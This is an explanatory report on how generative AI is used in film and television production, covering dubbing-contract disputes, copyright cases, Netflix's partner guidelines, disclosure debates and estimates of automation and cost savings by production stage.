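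Natascha Geisler, the German voice of Jennifer Lopez since *The Cell* in 2000, refused to sign and lost several jobs. In an August interview with TV-Media, *Ärger mit Netflix*, she said that dubbing actors wanted to control how their voices and acting were used, and that they weren't against technology. She objected most to having no choice about the clause, and said Netflix hadn't replied to her offer to keep working without it. This is her side of a contract dispute, though the lost jobs are consistent with what happened to other actors.

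In November the dispute affected two more popular series, *Lupin* and *The Diplomat*. Peters (2026) reports in *Netflix schafft sich ab* that Netflix changed their German voices because of the clause. Prime Video's guidelines advise keeping established voices because audiences associate them with a character or star, so Netflix is apparently willing to annoy some German subscribers to get the clause.

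Other German actors, not AI, have taken over the jobs that Geisler lost, although TV-Media's headline is about whether only AI voices will be left soon. If 80 out of 100 actors refuse to sign, Netflix can still dub a series with the other 20, and it collects their recordings. An actor who refuses alone therefore loses the work without protecting the profession. Those who sign don't necessarily favour AI and may just need the money.

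A model doesn't have to sound like Geisler to replace her. Netflix could correctly say that training a model on hundreds of voices is not the same as cloning any one of them, and that actors accept many contract terms they dislike. But to get meaningful consent, it could offer the training clause separately, for a separate fee, and give the part to the same actor either way. The number who signed would then show what actors think of the clause.

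Performers elsewhere have also tried to settle these questions in advance. In Japan, performers' and agents' groups called in 2024 for producers to keep AI voices out of animation and the dubbing of foreign films. In Britain, more than 900 people signed a letter in June 2026 against AI clauses in child voice actors' contracts (Knapp, 2026, *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts*). A child's voice is unusually tempting to clone because it changes at puberty and because child labour rules limit recording time. Studios sometimes cast women or young adults in children's roles, according to Prime Video's guidelines. A child is also less able than an adult to judge what a clause might mean in 20 years, and a parent normally signs the contract.

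In the United States, SAG-AFTRA reached a new agreement for television animation in October 2026. *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026) reports that the agreement expands AI protections and that members were to vote on it. The agreement can't directly help an actor in Munich, whose contract falls under German law.

### From a wide screen to a phone

Studios recut films and series for phones because much of their audience has moved there. According to The Economist, the producer Evan Shapiro calculates that people aged 13 to 54 in America and seven other big markets now spend more time on YouTube than on the output of Disney, Fox, Paramount, NBCUniversal and Warner Bros Discovery combined.

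The first step is finding scenes that work on their own. Software detects cuts by looking for frames that differ sharply from the previous one. It then groups shots that share a place and characters, and searches the transcript for a stretch with a beginning and an end. The hearse scene in the funeral-home comedy would suit a phone because it is short, needs no explanation and ends with a joke. A scene that relies on an hour of earlier story would not work there, even if it were the best in the film.

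A high-definition frame is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. The largest 9:16 crop for an upright phone screen is about 608 pixels wide, so a vertical version loses 68% of the picture. The software chooses what to keep by detecting faces and bodies, identifying who is speaking and following that person through the shot. It also has to smooth the movement of the crop so that the picture doesn't shake every time an actor nods.

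This works for one person talking, but the hearse shot has to show two people. Nell is at the wheel and Ruth is several metres away, behind the back bumper, so no upright crop can show both at a useful size. Following the speaker leaves out Ruth's muddy face, the same problem as in an automatic first cut. An editor could cut from Nell to Ruth or put one picture above the other, but someone first has to notice that the automatic version has lost the joke.

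Jonathan Verk, the founder of Social Department, says AI is particularly useful for this fiddly conversion. This is plausible because following a face for 45 seconds is tedious, and a person can check the result in under a minute. But Verk sells the service, and The Economist gives no figures for how many people watch the clips or go on to watch the series. A clip that is popular on TikTok may bring in very little money if none of its viewers subscribe.

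Live sport is harder to crop than an old series because the software can't analyse the whole shot first to see where the ball goes. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, works with Fox Sports to convert live broadcasts into vertical video with little delay. A two-second delay would let the software analyse 120 frames ahead at 60 frames a second, enough to start moving the crop before a long pass lands. A longer delay would help more, but viewers would hear their neighbours cheer a goal before they saw it.

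To recap a season before the next one begins, software has to follow a whole story. In November 2025 Amazon began testing AI video recaps, with selected clips and a synthetic narrator, on a few Prime Video series. It withdrew them the next month after viewers found mistakes in the one for *Fallout*. The narrator placed a character's flashbacks in the 1950s, but they are set in 2077, in a future America that looks like the 1950s. A model that relied on the cars and clothes could easily make this mistake. Anyone who had seen the series would have caught it in the few minutes it takes to check a recap.

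## Copyright, studio approval and disclosure

Suppose the makers of the funeral-home comedy use one image model to storyboard the hearse scene and to help make the film's opening aerial shot. Their studio might approve the storyboard in a day but refuse the shot, because the shot will be sold as part of the film while the storyboard stays in the production office. The studio has to satisfy distributors and insurers that it owns the film and hasn't copied anyone else's.

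### Three copyright problems

Developers train image and video models on huge collections of pictures and clips, often without the owners' permission. American law allows some unlicensed copying as "fair use". Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. In 2025 the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* found that training a language model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies was not. Other courts may disagree. Law360's *6 Copyright Cases To Watch In The Second Half Of 2026* (2026) includes an appeal over a legal research tool that allegedly used material from Westlaw, a legal database.

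Hollywood productions have already used some of the AI tools now facing copyright lawsuits. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, after Jon Erwin's team had used its image generator on *House of David*. Runway, another of Erwin's suppliers, faces a claim that it and two other companies trained AI on at least 100,000 copyrighted car photographs, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. The developer is the most likely defendant because it did the copying, but a court could order it to withdraw a model while a production is using it.

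Copying work to train an AI model raises the same copyright problem for a storyboard as for a finished shot, because the copying happened before either was made. But the studio could lose more on a finished shot, since removing one from a film already in cinemas is expensive, while an artist can redraw four storyboard frames in an afternoon.

A generated picture can also resemble a protected work too closely, regardless of how the developer trained the model. Copyright doesn't protect the idea of a hearse stuck in mud, but a model asked for a funny hearse could easily produce a white Cadillac with red fins, much like the car in *Ghostbusters*. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that copyright protects the Batmobile as a character, so copying a famous car is a real risk. If the car stayed in the released film, the owner of *Ghostbusters* could sue, and the director's failure to notice the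 likeness would be no defence.

A copyright owner has to prove substantial similarity, which can be hard. In July 2026 a New York judge dismissed a freelance artist's claim that the publisher Hachette had used AI to adapt his pictures for book covers, because the artist hadn't shown that the covers were similar enough, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. But a company with a good defence may still face a long case. Alcon Entertainment, a producer of *Blade Runner 2049*, accuses Tesla of using AI to imitate the film in publicity. The court declined to decide fair use at the outset and said that summary judgment, after both sides have gathered evidence, is probably the earliest suitable stage, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Alcon Entertainment LLC v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

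The third problem is ownership. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that copyright doesn't cover purely AI-generated material, and that prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the result. Copyright does cover human work that remains perceptible in the output, and a film doesn't lose protection because AI was used as an aid. The Office decides borderline cases individually.

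No court ruling had changed this position by the summer of 2026. On 2 March the Supreme Court refused to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which left in place a decision that an AI system can't be an author (Mills 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). Stephen Thaler had named his own system as the author, so the case didn't settle what happens when a person writes the prompts.

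*Allen v. Perlmutter* may help settle whether prompting an AI model is enough for copyright. Jason Allen used over 600 prompts in Midjourney to make a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He compares the model to a camera, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*. The Copyright Office replied in January 2026 that the image Midjourney produced can't be copyrighted, and that Allen only "modestly revised" it afterwards (*US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment*). The case was still undecided when Romano Law published *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* in July 2026.

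Allen's comparison has some force, because photographers also get credit for pictures full of things they didn't plan. But a photographer chooses the position and the lens, and the camera records what is there. A video model produces a different shot from the same prompt each time it starts from new noise. The Office's argument is therefore strongest against a shot made only from a text prompt, and much weaker against Erwin's method of filming an actor with a real camera and making the model follow the footage.

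A film with some AI-generated footage would probably be protected by copyright, except for the generated parts. The Office took this approach to the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, protecting its text and arrangement but not its generated images. If the comedy's aerial shot came entirely from a prompt, a rival might be free to copy those ten seconds but not the scenes that follow. That would do the studio little harm. Losing protection for a generated main character would do much more, because a studio earns money from sequels and toys only if it can stop other companies from selling the same character.

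### Netflix's rules for its production partners

Netflix published guidance on generative AI in August 2025 for the companies that make its films and series, including their effects suppliers. Partners must tell their Netflix contact about any intended use. They then check it against five principles, which TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* quotes in full:

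- The output doesn't copy recognisable features of material that the production doesn't own.
- The tool doesn't store production data, reuse it or train on it.
- The tool runs in a secure company environment where possible.
- The generated material is temporary and won't be in the finished film.
- AI doesn't replace or create performances, or do union-covered work, without consent.

If all five hold, telling the contact may be enough. If the answer to any of them is "no" or "unsure", the partner has to ask before going ahead. Final footage, an actor's likeness, personal data and other people's intellectual property always need written approval. Netflix also supplies a table of typical uses, which *AI Might be a Threat that Computer-Generated Graphics Have Not Been* (2025) reproduces. Together with the main text, it works roughly like this:

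| Proposed use | What the partner has to do |
|---|---|
| Mood boards and reference pictures | Tell Netflix |
| A generated sign or poster in the background | Tell Netflix early, and ask for review if the story depends on it |
| A main character, an important visual or a central setting | Get written approval |
| De-aging or a synthetic voice | Get legal review and any consent the performer must give |
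| Training a model on celebrity faces or another artist's work | Clear the rights and ask Netflix |
| Putting unreleased scripts or images into a tool | Use a secure tool that Netflix has approved, or ask for review |

The storyboard for the hearse scene should pass easily if the artist is careful about data. The frames are temporary and don't need a real actor's face. But if she pastes the script into a free chatbot, she gives unreleased Netflix material to a company that may train on it. If she uses an approved tool and keeps stills from *Ghostbusters* out of her reference pictures, telling her contact should be enough.

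Once the director wants the aerial shot in the film, it fails the fourth principle and the production needs written approval, even if the same model made the shot on the same secure computer. Nobody in it is recognisable, so the rules on performers hardly matter. Netflix would probably ask where the gate came from and how much of the shot people had made. Under the guidance, the final version of prominent generated props should have "meaningful human input", which would help here too. The artist could start from the production's own photograph of the gate and add the real hearse from other footage, which would also give the studio a better claim to own the shot.

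Netflix has separate rules for performers. It requires consent for a digital replica, but each use needs no further consent if the performance stays substantially as scripted or recorded, the action would be unsafe for a person, or the performer would be unrecognisable. A model trained to alter an actor may be used only on the production it was trained for. Ordinary timing changes generally need no consent, so holding Nell's blank look for another half-second would probably be fine. Netflix urges caution about any edit that alters the emotional tone, such as giving her a smile.

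The guidance also warns against invented footage that viewers could mistake for real events, such as a fake news report. *The American Experiment*, a documentary with AI-enhanced battles, probably doesn't break that rule, because viewers are unlikely to think that somebody filmed the American Revolution.

Netflix's rules aren't entirely consistent. The table leaves a background poster partly to the partner's judgment, while the main text requires written approval for anything generated that ends up in the film. Cartoon Brew takes the stricter reading, even for props. Netflix also depends on its partners to report what they do, as the copyright lawyer Mark Lezama points out in Knobbe Martens' *Mark Lezama Discusses Netflix's AI Content Policy with World Trademark Review*. An overworked effects supplier could skip the form, and Netflix might not notice. Netflix does release series with AI-generated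 shots, so the principle that generated material should be temporary triggers a review rather than a ban.

No other big studio seems to have published rules in comparable detail. Disney's position has to be inferred from its deals and its lawyers' letters. Directors have a small protection in their guild's 2026 contract, which obliges companies to tell them in advance if they will be required to use AI, according to The A.V. Club.

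### Seedance 2.0 and the Disney licence

In February 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, released a video model called Seedance 2.0. Within days, a generated clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop had spread online. Other users made videos with Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob SquarePants. In PetaPixel's *Hollywood is Freaking Out* (2026), Rhett Reese, a screenwriter on *Deadpool*, predicts that one person will soon be able to do the work of a studio.

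Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter over Seedance 2.0, and Paramount, Warner Bros, Netflix and Sony did the same. On 20 February the studios' trade body, the Motion Picture Association, sent its own letter, its first to a major AI company (Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026)). Its chairman, Charles Rivkin, had already accused Seedance of using American works without permission "on a massive scale" (TheWrap's *Disney Hits ByteDance With Cease-and-Desist*).

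The studios probably had a much better copyright case over characters than over the Cruise–Pitt clip, although the clip was the most famous example. Copyright doesn't protect a face, so a studio would have to show that the clip copied one of its films. Cruise and Pitt themselves could object under laws on the use of a person's likeness. An expert quoted in Information Age's *China's Seedance AI video model freaks out Hollywood* (2026) thought the clips were perhaps too short to copy a storyline, but noted that Spider-Man and the video-game character Mario are based on protected artwork.

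ByteDance said it was strengthening its safeguards, which were meant to block famous characters and fake videos of celebrities, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026). The public statement in Engadget's *ByteDance promises to tighten up its new AI video generator* gives no details, and the trade body replied that it needed "far more than general statements". A filter that rejects the name "Spider-Man" might still accept a request for a teenager in a red and blue suit with a web pattern. *Seedance 2.0 sparks backlash* (2026), from the European Union advisory service IP Helpdesk, raises the separate question of what ByteDance used to train the model, which filters can't resolve.

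In December 2025, Disney announced a three-year licence that would let users of OpenAI's Sora make short videos with more than 200 Disney characters, though not with actors' faces or voices. Disney also planned to invest $1bn in OpenAI. The same month, it accused Google of infringement in a letter. Disney evidently objected to the use of its characters without permission and payment, rather than to all AI video of them.

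The deal collapsed when OpenAI shut Sora down in March 2026. The A.V. Club reports a rumour that OpenAI was short of computing power, and treats the collapse as a sign of Hollywood's poor judgment about AI. The collapse is rather weak evidence about film-making, because the licence was for fans' clips. It does show that permission to use a character is of little use if the company running the tool closes it. A shutdown would be a worse problem for a studio halfway through a film, since another model might not be able to match the finished shots.

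### Why studios keep quiet

Studios have reasons to take the "don't ask, don't tell" approach to AI that one observer described to The Economist. Disclosure can anger viewers before anyone has seen the work, as Amazon found with *Punky Duck*. The editor of *The Brutalist* caused an argument by saying that AI had been used to correct a few vowels. Other film-makers may conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

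Union relations are another reason for studios not to disclose their use of AI. Writers, actors and directors have all negotiated over AI, and a studio that boasts of replacing a week of work with it gives a union an example to use in the next contract talks. Disclosure may also help someone who wants to sue, by revealing which model made a shot or that the studio has a weak claim to own the shot.

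Reputation is also a factor. The Los Angeles Times called AI Hollywood's "new cosmetic surgery", a phrase Semafor repeats, because everyone knows about it and few people admit to it. The comparison also fits because people notice only the bad examples and assume that all the work looks like that.

Some studios disclose their use of AI, and AFP's July story, as published by the South African newspaper The Citizen, described studios as using it more and more openly. In January 2023, Netflix's Japanese branch announced that AI had generated backgrounds for a short animated film, *Dog and Boy*. Netflix attributed the decision to a labour shortage in Japanese animation. Cartoon Brew points out that the film predates *The Eternaut*, which many reports assumed was Netflix's first use of generative AI in an original production.

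Disclosure also depends on the audience. Investors could infer from Netflix's July letter to shareholders that costs might fall, but subscribers couldn't tell from it whether AI had made the crowd in a series they were watching.

Polls give some support to disclosure. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked American adults how important it was to be able to tell whether AI or people had made pictures, videos and text. 76% said it was extremely or very important, and 53% had little or no confidence that they could tell. But the question covered everything from news photographs to school essays, so it is poor evidence of how many people would refuse to watch *Young Washington*.

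A question about AI in films would need to specify how AI was used. For the same film, people could be asked "Would you watch a film made with AI?", which could make them think of Tilly Norwood, or "Would you mind if AI had removed a stunt wire?", which would sound harmless to most of them.

### The argument over labels

*The Film Industry Needs an AI Rating System* (Kaufman, 2026) proposes labels modelled on the American age ratings, which began in 1968. Labels would let viewers who object to generated actors avoid them, and make it easier for people who work without AI to get credit for it. Kaufman admits that the age ratings have had double standards and put an unfair burden on independent film-makers. A similar AI system could do the same, because a four-person production can't employ someone to keep records of every tool, as a large studio can.

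The case for disclosure is strongest for documentaries, where viewers rely on the pictures as evidence. A generated interview could change what they believe about a real person. The International Documentary Association has published a call for legally enforceable standards on labelling synthetic media.

Some productions already carry labels about how they were made. *Heretic*, a 2024 film from A24, ended with a statement that nobody had used generative AI to make it, and the 2025 series *Pluribus* carried the line "This show was made by humans". These claims are hard to check because the producer of a film with several effects suppliers would need to know what every artist did, including whether an ordinary editing program had filled a gap in an image with generated pixels.

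The main objection to a compulsory label is that it may give viewers too little information. If the same symbol covers a repaired sky and a generated lead actor, it will soon appear on nearly everything, and viewers will ignore it. It could also put honest productions at a disadvantage, because one that admits to a single altered shot would look worse than one that hides a hundred. A short statement in the credits, such as "AI generated the crowds in two scenes", would be more useful than a symbol and fairly easy to write. Replicas of dead performers and invented documentary footage deserve a more prominent notice.

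### Kathleen Kennedy's framework

The producer Kathleen Kennedy, who ran Lucasfilm until January 2026, and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, organised a private group that has tried to replace the yes-or-no question. Its film-makers, studio executives and technologists began meeting in November 2023. Rushfield (2026), who attended the meetings, published the group's proposal in *First Look* on 20 August 2026, days after an event with 120 participants.

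The proposal, *Human Generative Workflows*, sorts the AI used in final footage into three categories:

- **Utility tools** do jobs that usually have a right answer, such as removing noise or tracing an outline. The group says copyright generally covers the results.
- **Human generative workflows** put generative models under an artist's detailed control, often with a small custom model trained on the production's own pictures. The group says copyright covers these results too.
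- **Machine generative** work comes from prompts alone and replaces human creative work. The group says copyright probably doesn't cover it.

Its example of the middle category is *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, a Google DeepMind short that about 45 people worked on. The team trained models on its own concept art, gave them rough animation to follow, and painted over results it disliked. The group argues that people authored every frame, even though models generated them all.

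This classification describes authorship better than a count of films that "use AI". It also complements Netflix's rules, which depend mainly on where a picture will appear, because it is based on how an artist made the picture. In the comedy, an aerial shot generated from a single prompt would be machine generative. The same view could belong in the middle category if an artist painted the gate, set the camera's path in a 3D scene and corrected the output by hand.

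The copyright labels imply too much certainty. The Copyright Office judges each case separately and protects only what people contributed, so using the right workflow can't guarantee that a studio owns the copyright in every part of an image. It is also unclear where the utility category ends. The group includes wire removal in it, but when a model has to generate a background that no camera recorded, there may be no single right answer.

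The group deliberately left training data, consent and job losses for later discussions. That was probably necessary to get agreement, but these issues are much of what people are angry about. A custom model trained on an artist's own paintings usually starts from a larger model, which may have been trained on other people's work without permission. Some participants also have a commercial interest in making the middle category respectable. A Google vice-president helped organise the meetings, and Google makes the tools used in the main example.

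Magpie, an outside commentator, calls the framework sensible but doubts that film-makers will be the ones who decide. As next steps, the group asks for responses to its vocabulary and suggests starting negotiations with consent for machine-generated versions of actors, where it thinks agreement is closest.

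## How far each stage is automated

Kennedy's categories describe how an artist made a particular image. Comparing whole stages of film-making requires figures, and the published figures often measure different things.

Suppose 100 films of similar size are in progress. On 90 of them, assistant editors use AI to transcribe the footage, which replaces about 5% of the work of editing. Five of the 100 get an automatic German dub, and software does 95% of the work on it. Editing looks far more automated than dubbing by number of films, but far less by the share of work replaced on each film. Multiplying the two figures gives similar totals, 4.5% of all the editing and 4.75% of all the German dubbing. Audiences encounter only the dubs directly.

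*Reach* is the share of productions that use any AI at a stage. *Depth* is how much of the stage's work the software does on those productions. *Screen share* is how much of what their audiences see or hear from that stage was generated by a model. Most published statistics about Hollywood measure reach, but many readers mistake them for measures of depth.

### Netflix's 300 titles

The best-known figure is the one in Netflix's July letter: "roughly 300" titles in 2026, with "the largest concentration of work in post-production".

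Netflix set no minimum level of use for a title to count, so one mood board might be enough. It counted titles by the year people used the tools, so some of the 300 may not come out until 2027. Netflix did not publish a list of the titles. It also did not say how many titles it was working on in total, so nobody can calculate what percentage the 300 represent.

For a rough sense of scale, ProdPro, a company that tracks productions, counts 1,310 scripted live-action films and series that started filming in 2025 in its *2026 TV & Film Industry Outlook Report* (2026). These had budgets of $1m or more and were in English or for a big American distributor. Netflix's 300 would be 23% of that total, which seems a lot for one company's AI projects, so Netflix's count must cover more than scripted live action. It includes at least one documentary, and probably animation, reality shows and many small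 uses.

Netflix's phrase about post-production describes where the work was, not how many titles used AI there. If 250 titles used AI only for concept art and 50 used it for long effects sequences, post-production would have most of the work but a minority of the titles. Fortune reported that "the bulk of it" was in post-production, which goes further than Netflix did. If post-production had 40% of the work, planning 35% and filming 25%, post-production would have the largest concentration but less than half of the total.

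In October, Sung Q Lee, who oversees Netflix's productions in Asia and the Pacific, gave the same figure, "about 300", at the Busan film festival. The A.V. Club's *You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec* took this to cover the past few years, while the July letter had said 2026. Lee was most likely repeating the July figure, so his remark doesn't show that use had stopped growing. He said the uses included previs, production design, set dressing, editing and effects, but he named no titles. Netflix's named examples had all been effects, so it had still given none for editing. Netflix's third-quarter results on 20 October brought mostly other news, and Ortutay and Chapman (2026), in *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower*, concentrated on advertising, a new head of content and planned layoffs.

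Amazon's and Disney's use of AI is harder to measure because their best-known disclosures describe single projects, such as Amazon's English version of *Maxton Hall* and Disney's theme-park designs. Nobody can calculate from these what share of either company's films used AI.

### What the studios were hiring for

The studios' job advertisements are another way to compare the stages. The Los Angeles Times found nearly 30 AI vacancies in late June 2026, roughly 12% of the 250 or so that Bahamonde reports. The extracts on Slashdot describe several of the jobs, and Semafor describes one more, at Netflix.

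| Employer | What the advertisements asked for | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial Light & Magic, Disney's effects company | Supervisors to explore new technology, including machine learning, and develop ways of working with it | Effects |
| Skywalker Sound, Disney's sound company | Apparently, people to build its own models for soundtracks, voice separation and voice transfer | Sound and dubbing |
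| Disney's research staff | PhD-level researchers in graphics and AI for Pixar and Disney films, and people to get their results into studio use | Effects and animation |
| Disney's content security team | Three people to assess AI tools, fight piracy and protect rights | None |
| Amazon | A senior executive to spread AI tools across production, and staff for automation and for classifying content | Several |
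| Netflix | A "Manager, Generative Workflows" | Not clear |
| Universal, Paramount, Warner Bros and Sony | Staff for marketing, distribution and audience analysis | After the film is finished |

Industrial Light & Magic seems less sure than Skywalker Sound of how it will use AI. It advertised for a supervisor to "explore" the technology, which suggests it hasn't settled on a method, though that may just be the usual vague language of job advertisements. Skywalker Sound builds its own models, so it presumably has a fairly definite idea of what it wants them to do.

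Public opinion may be part of the reason none of the jobs involved AI scripts or AI actors. Luminate's *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026) reports that Americans object most to those two uses. In an earlier Luminate survey, described in Advanced Television's *30% of consumers uncomfortable with GenAI in animation* (2025), 46% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI copies of living or dead actors and 30% with AI illustrations in animation. But the studios may equally be hiring for the tasks the tools do best, and the tools are worst at scripts and lead performances.

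The survey is small and covers only one month. If the newspaper had classified ten advertisements differently, the share would have been 8% or 16%. It may also have counted jobs in which AI was a minor part. The three security jobs are mainly about protecting Disney from other people's AI.

The larger problem is that studios' careers pages leave out many film jobs. Productions typically hire crews film by film, and studios send much of their effects work to outside companies. A compositor who uses AI all day at one of those companies would not appear in the survey. The survey is good evidence of where the studios expected to need permanent staff, but it can't measure reach, depth or screen share.

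### Surveys by stage

ProdPro asked studio executives about their plans in January 2026. On average they intended to use AI on 32% of their projects for the year, up from 29% a year earlier. Answers ranged from none to nearly all, which is unsurprising when each company has its own approval rules. The studios' top five uses, in ProdPro's order, were:

1. Post-production, including sound clean-up, temporary dialogue and help with editing
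2. Effects and visual development
3. Planning, including script breakdowns, schedules and budgets
4. Concept art, storyboards and previs
5. Office work

Executives most often named effects as the area where AI would soon matter most, and gave on-set automation a lower priority. ProdPro's survey is the most useful one of Hollywood by stage, but it gives no percentage for any single stage. ProdPro says it surveyed more than 100 executives, but that total includes suppliers such as equipment companies, so the number from studios was smaller. The 32% also seems to be a simple average of the answers, in which an executive with three films counts as much as one with 50. The survey's examples include using ChatGPT to organise an office, which few viewers would have in mind when they object to AI in films.

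In McKinsey's interviews with more than 20 media leaders, development and pre-production were furthest along in using AI. In post-production, producers were already using it to dub films, cut clips and search video libraries. Filming was furthest behind, which the leaders attributed to the limits of the tools, protections for performers and writers, and worries about what viewers would accept.

Documentary-makers lean even further towards using AI in the early stages. In preliminary results from the International Documentary Association's *Filmmaker Survey Generative AI and Documentary Film* (2025), 64% intended to use generative AI for research, 64% for writing proposals and 47% for previs. Most did not intend to use it for composing a score (79%), writing a script (66%) or recording narration (64%). These are intentions from 2025. Documentary-makers also write a lot of grant applications,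 so the figure for proposals probably doesn't apply to Hollywood studio films.

*The Limits of Disruption* gives a very different account of effects artists' work from Netflix's. The study, based on interviews and news coverage from the first half of 2025, finds that artists had few real uses for generative AI. They valued it mainly for early ideas, quick prototypes and help with decisions.

These sources may be compatible, because AI could be used most widely in planning even if effects account for more of the work. Video models also improved a great deal between early 2025 and the summer of 2026, so repeating the effects interviews would probably show more use of AI in finished shots, though perhaps not in most of them.

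Film workers' secret use of AI could change all these figures. In July 2026 the software company Filmustage surveyed 1,000 American film workers for *The Show Must Go On*. Nearly half said they had passed off AI-generated work as their own, and one in five said they did so routinely. Filmustage sells AI planning software and argues that workers should adopt such tools, so it benefits from this result. It also gives no breakdown by stage, and the work could be anything from a background painting to a budget memo. Still, an executive who tells ProdPro that a third of the slate will use AI can't count the use that staff hide. Luminate described the studios in April 2026 as "slow and restrictive" about AI in production, though their employees may be quicker to use it than studio policies suggest.

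### From a cheaper stage to a cheaper film

Claims about cost have the same weakness as claims about use, because a large saving on one task can be a small saving on a film. The total is

saving on the film = the sum, over all stages, of *b* × *w* × *c*,

where *b* is the stage's share of the budget, *w* is the share of its work that people do with AI, and *c* is the cut in the cost of that work. Take a film that spends 20% of its budget on effects. If artists use AI for half of the effects work and that half becomes 50% cheaper, the film costs 20% × 50% × 50% = 5% less. Netflix's claim that AI halved the cost of footage in *The American Experiment* supplies only *c*.

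The saving at each stage has to be a net figure, after subtracting the costs of software, failed attempts and repairs, so it can be negative. Work at one stage can also save money at another. If better previsualization prevents a reshoot, for example, the saving counts under filming, where the money would have been spent.

Here is the whole sum for an invented $40m film. Every input is an assumption.

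| Part of the budget | Share of budget | Work done with AI | Cost cut on that work | Saving on the film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script, director and cast | 25% | 5% | 20% | 0.25% |
| Planning | 5% | 40% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Filming | 40% | 5% | 50% | 1% |
| Effects | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Editing, sound and the rest of post-production | 10% | 30% | 30% | 0.9% |
| Total | 100% | | | 7.75% |

The film saves $3.1m, nearly two-thirds of it on effects. The budget is plausible, because planning and post-production make up 47% of it when the fees for the script, director and cast are excluded, close to the "about half" in McKinsey's *How AI could reinvent film and TV production*. A small drama with few effects would save much less, and an animated film could save more because it has no shoot.

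### Testing the forecasts

Morgan Stanley's *How AI Benefits—and Threatens—the Entertainment Industry* (2025) contains the most widely repeated forecast, that television and film costs could fall by "as much as 30%". By August 2026, AI Magazine (2026) was printing this upper limit in large type as a cut of "almost a third", without the words "as much as".

It is also unclear what the 30% applies to. Morgan Stanley says spending on content makes up about half of the total expenses of television and film production companies. If the 30% applies to total expenses and all the savings come from content, spending on content would have to fall by 60%. If it applies only to content, total expenses would fall by 15%. The second reading is more natural and is the one to test against a film's budget.

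Studio executives told McKinsey they expected efficiency gains of as much as 80 to 90% in effects and 3D modelling. Under the most generous assumption, AI would do all the effects work on the $40m film and make it 80% cheaper. That would save 16% of the budget and bring the film's total saving to about 19%. These figures may be too high, because an 80% gain in efficiency could mean 80% more work per hour, which would cut the cost of effects by only 44%.

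The other 11 percentage points would have to come mostly from filming. Replacing about 40% of the shoot with AI, at a quarter of the cost, could save that much. Morgan Stanley does predict that companies will replace "physical production with digital or virtual components". So a 30% saving is possible for a production like *Moses*, which Erwin shot in a week on a soundstage. It is much too high for a studio that films normally and uses AI on the effects, which is closer to what ProdPro's executives were planning.

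The South Korean director Kang Yun-sung told the Busan audience that AI had cut the projected cost of his next film, *The Gulf of Aden*, by around 40%. He similarly attributed the saving to a shorter, simpler shoot as well as to effects. The figure is a forecast he made to raise finance. According to the A.V. Club, *Run to the West*, an earlier AI-assisted feature he helped produce, did badly with both critics and audiences.

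Other forecasts measure something wider or narrower than the saving from generative AI:

- TheWrap's *AI Can Shave Millions From Film Production Costs Without Replacing Creatives* reports a figure of 15 to 20% for a blockbuster, from the consultancy Bain. In its own account, Bain & Company puts the saving at $30m to $40m and around 25 weeks, which implies a budget of about $200m. But Bain was also counting LED walls and game engines, so generative AI accounts for only part of it.
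- McKinsey estimates that AI will affect about 20% of American spending on original content within five years, or some $10bn in 2030. That is the spending AI could touch (*b* × *w*), before any saving. If costs there fell by half, the industry would save 10%. At the gains of 5 to 10% that executives reported for particular uses, it would save 1 to 2%.
- The Peak says AI tools can cut production costs by "up to 50%". For a whole film, AI would have to halve the cost of everything, including the star.

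Even if forecasts of savings were correct, budgets might not fall. One studio executive told McKinsey that when effects get cheaper, "the movie doesn't get cheaper" because the studio spends the money on better pictures. Industry veterans cited in Lake (2025) similarly thought AI would help with efficiency but couldn't fix the high costs caused by competition between streaming services.

### The stages compared

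No source measures all the stages the same way, so any ranking involves judgment. The table below lists the stages roughly from most to least automated and rates each one "high", "medium" or "low" relative to the others. Generated backdrops count as effects even when they appear behind the actors during filming.

Effects rank first because AI is widely used in them and audiences see the results, although most effects shots in the first season of *House of David* didn't use AI. Dubbing can be automated most fully, since software can do every step, but few major titles are known to rely on it. Editing is the hardest to rank. Lee and ProdPro's executives both mention it, but there is no well-documented film in which AI did the editing, so its low rank could change quickly if an editor described one.

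| Stage | Reach | Depth | Screen share | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects and generated shots | High | Medium | Medium | Strong on reach and screen share, from named shots and company disclosures; weak on depth |
| Dubbing and phone versions | Low | High | High | Strong for individual titles; weak on reach |
| De-aging and digital replicas | Low | Medium | High | Strong for a few films; weak on depth |
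| Concept art, storyboards and previs | High | Medium | Low | Moderate on reach, from surveys and Netflix; weak on depth |
| Sound clean-up | Medium | Medium | Low | Moderate on reach, from ProdPro's survey; weak on depth |
| Breakdown, schedule and budget | Medium | Medium | None | Weak, and mostly from companies that sell the software |
| Script development | Medium | Low | Low | Moderate on coverage at small companies; weak on writing |
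| Editing | Medium | Low | Low | Weak, with no well-documented film |
| Filming | Low | Low | Low | Moderate, because ProdPro and McKinsey agree |

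## Which crafts are most exposed

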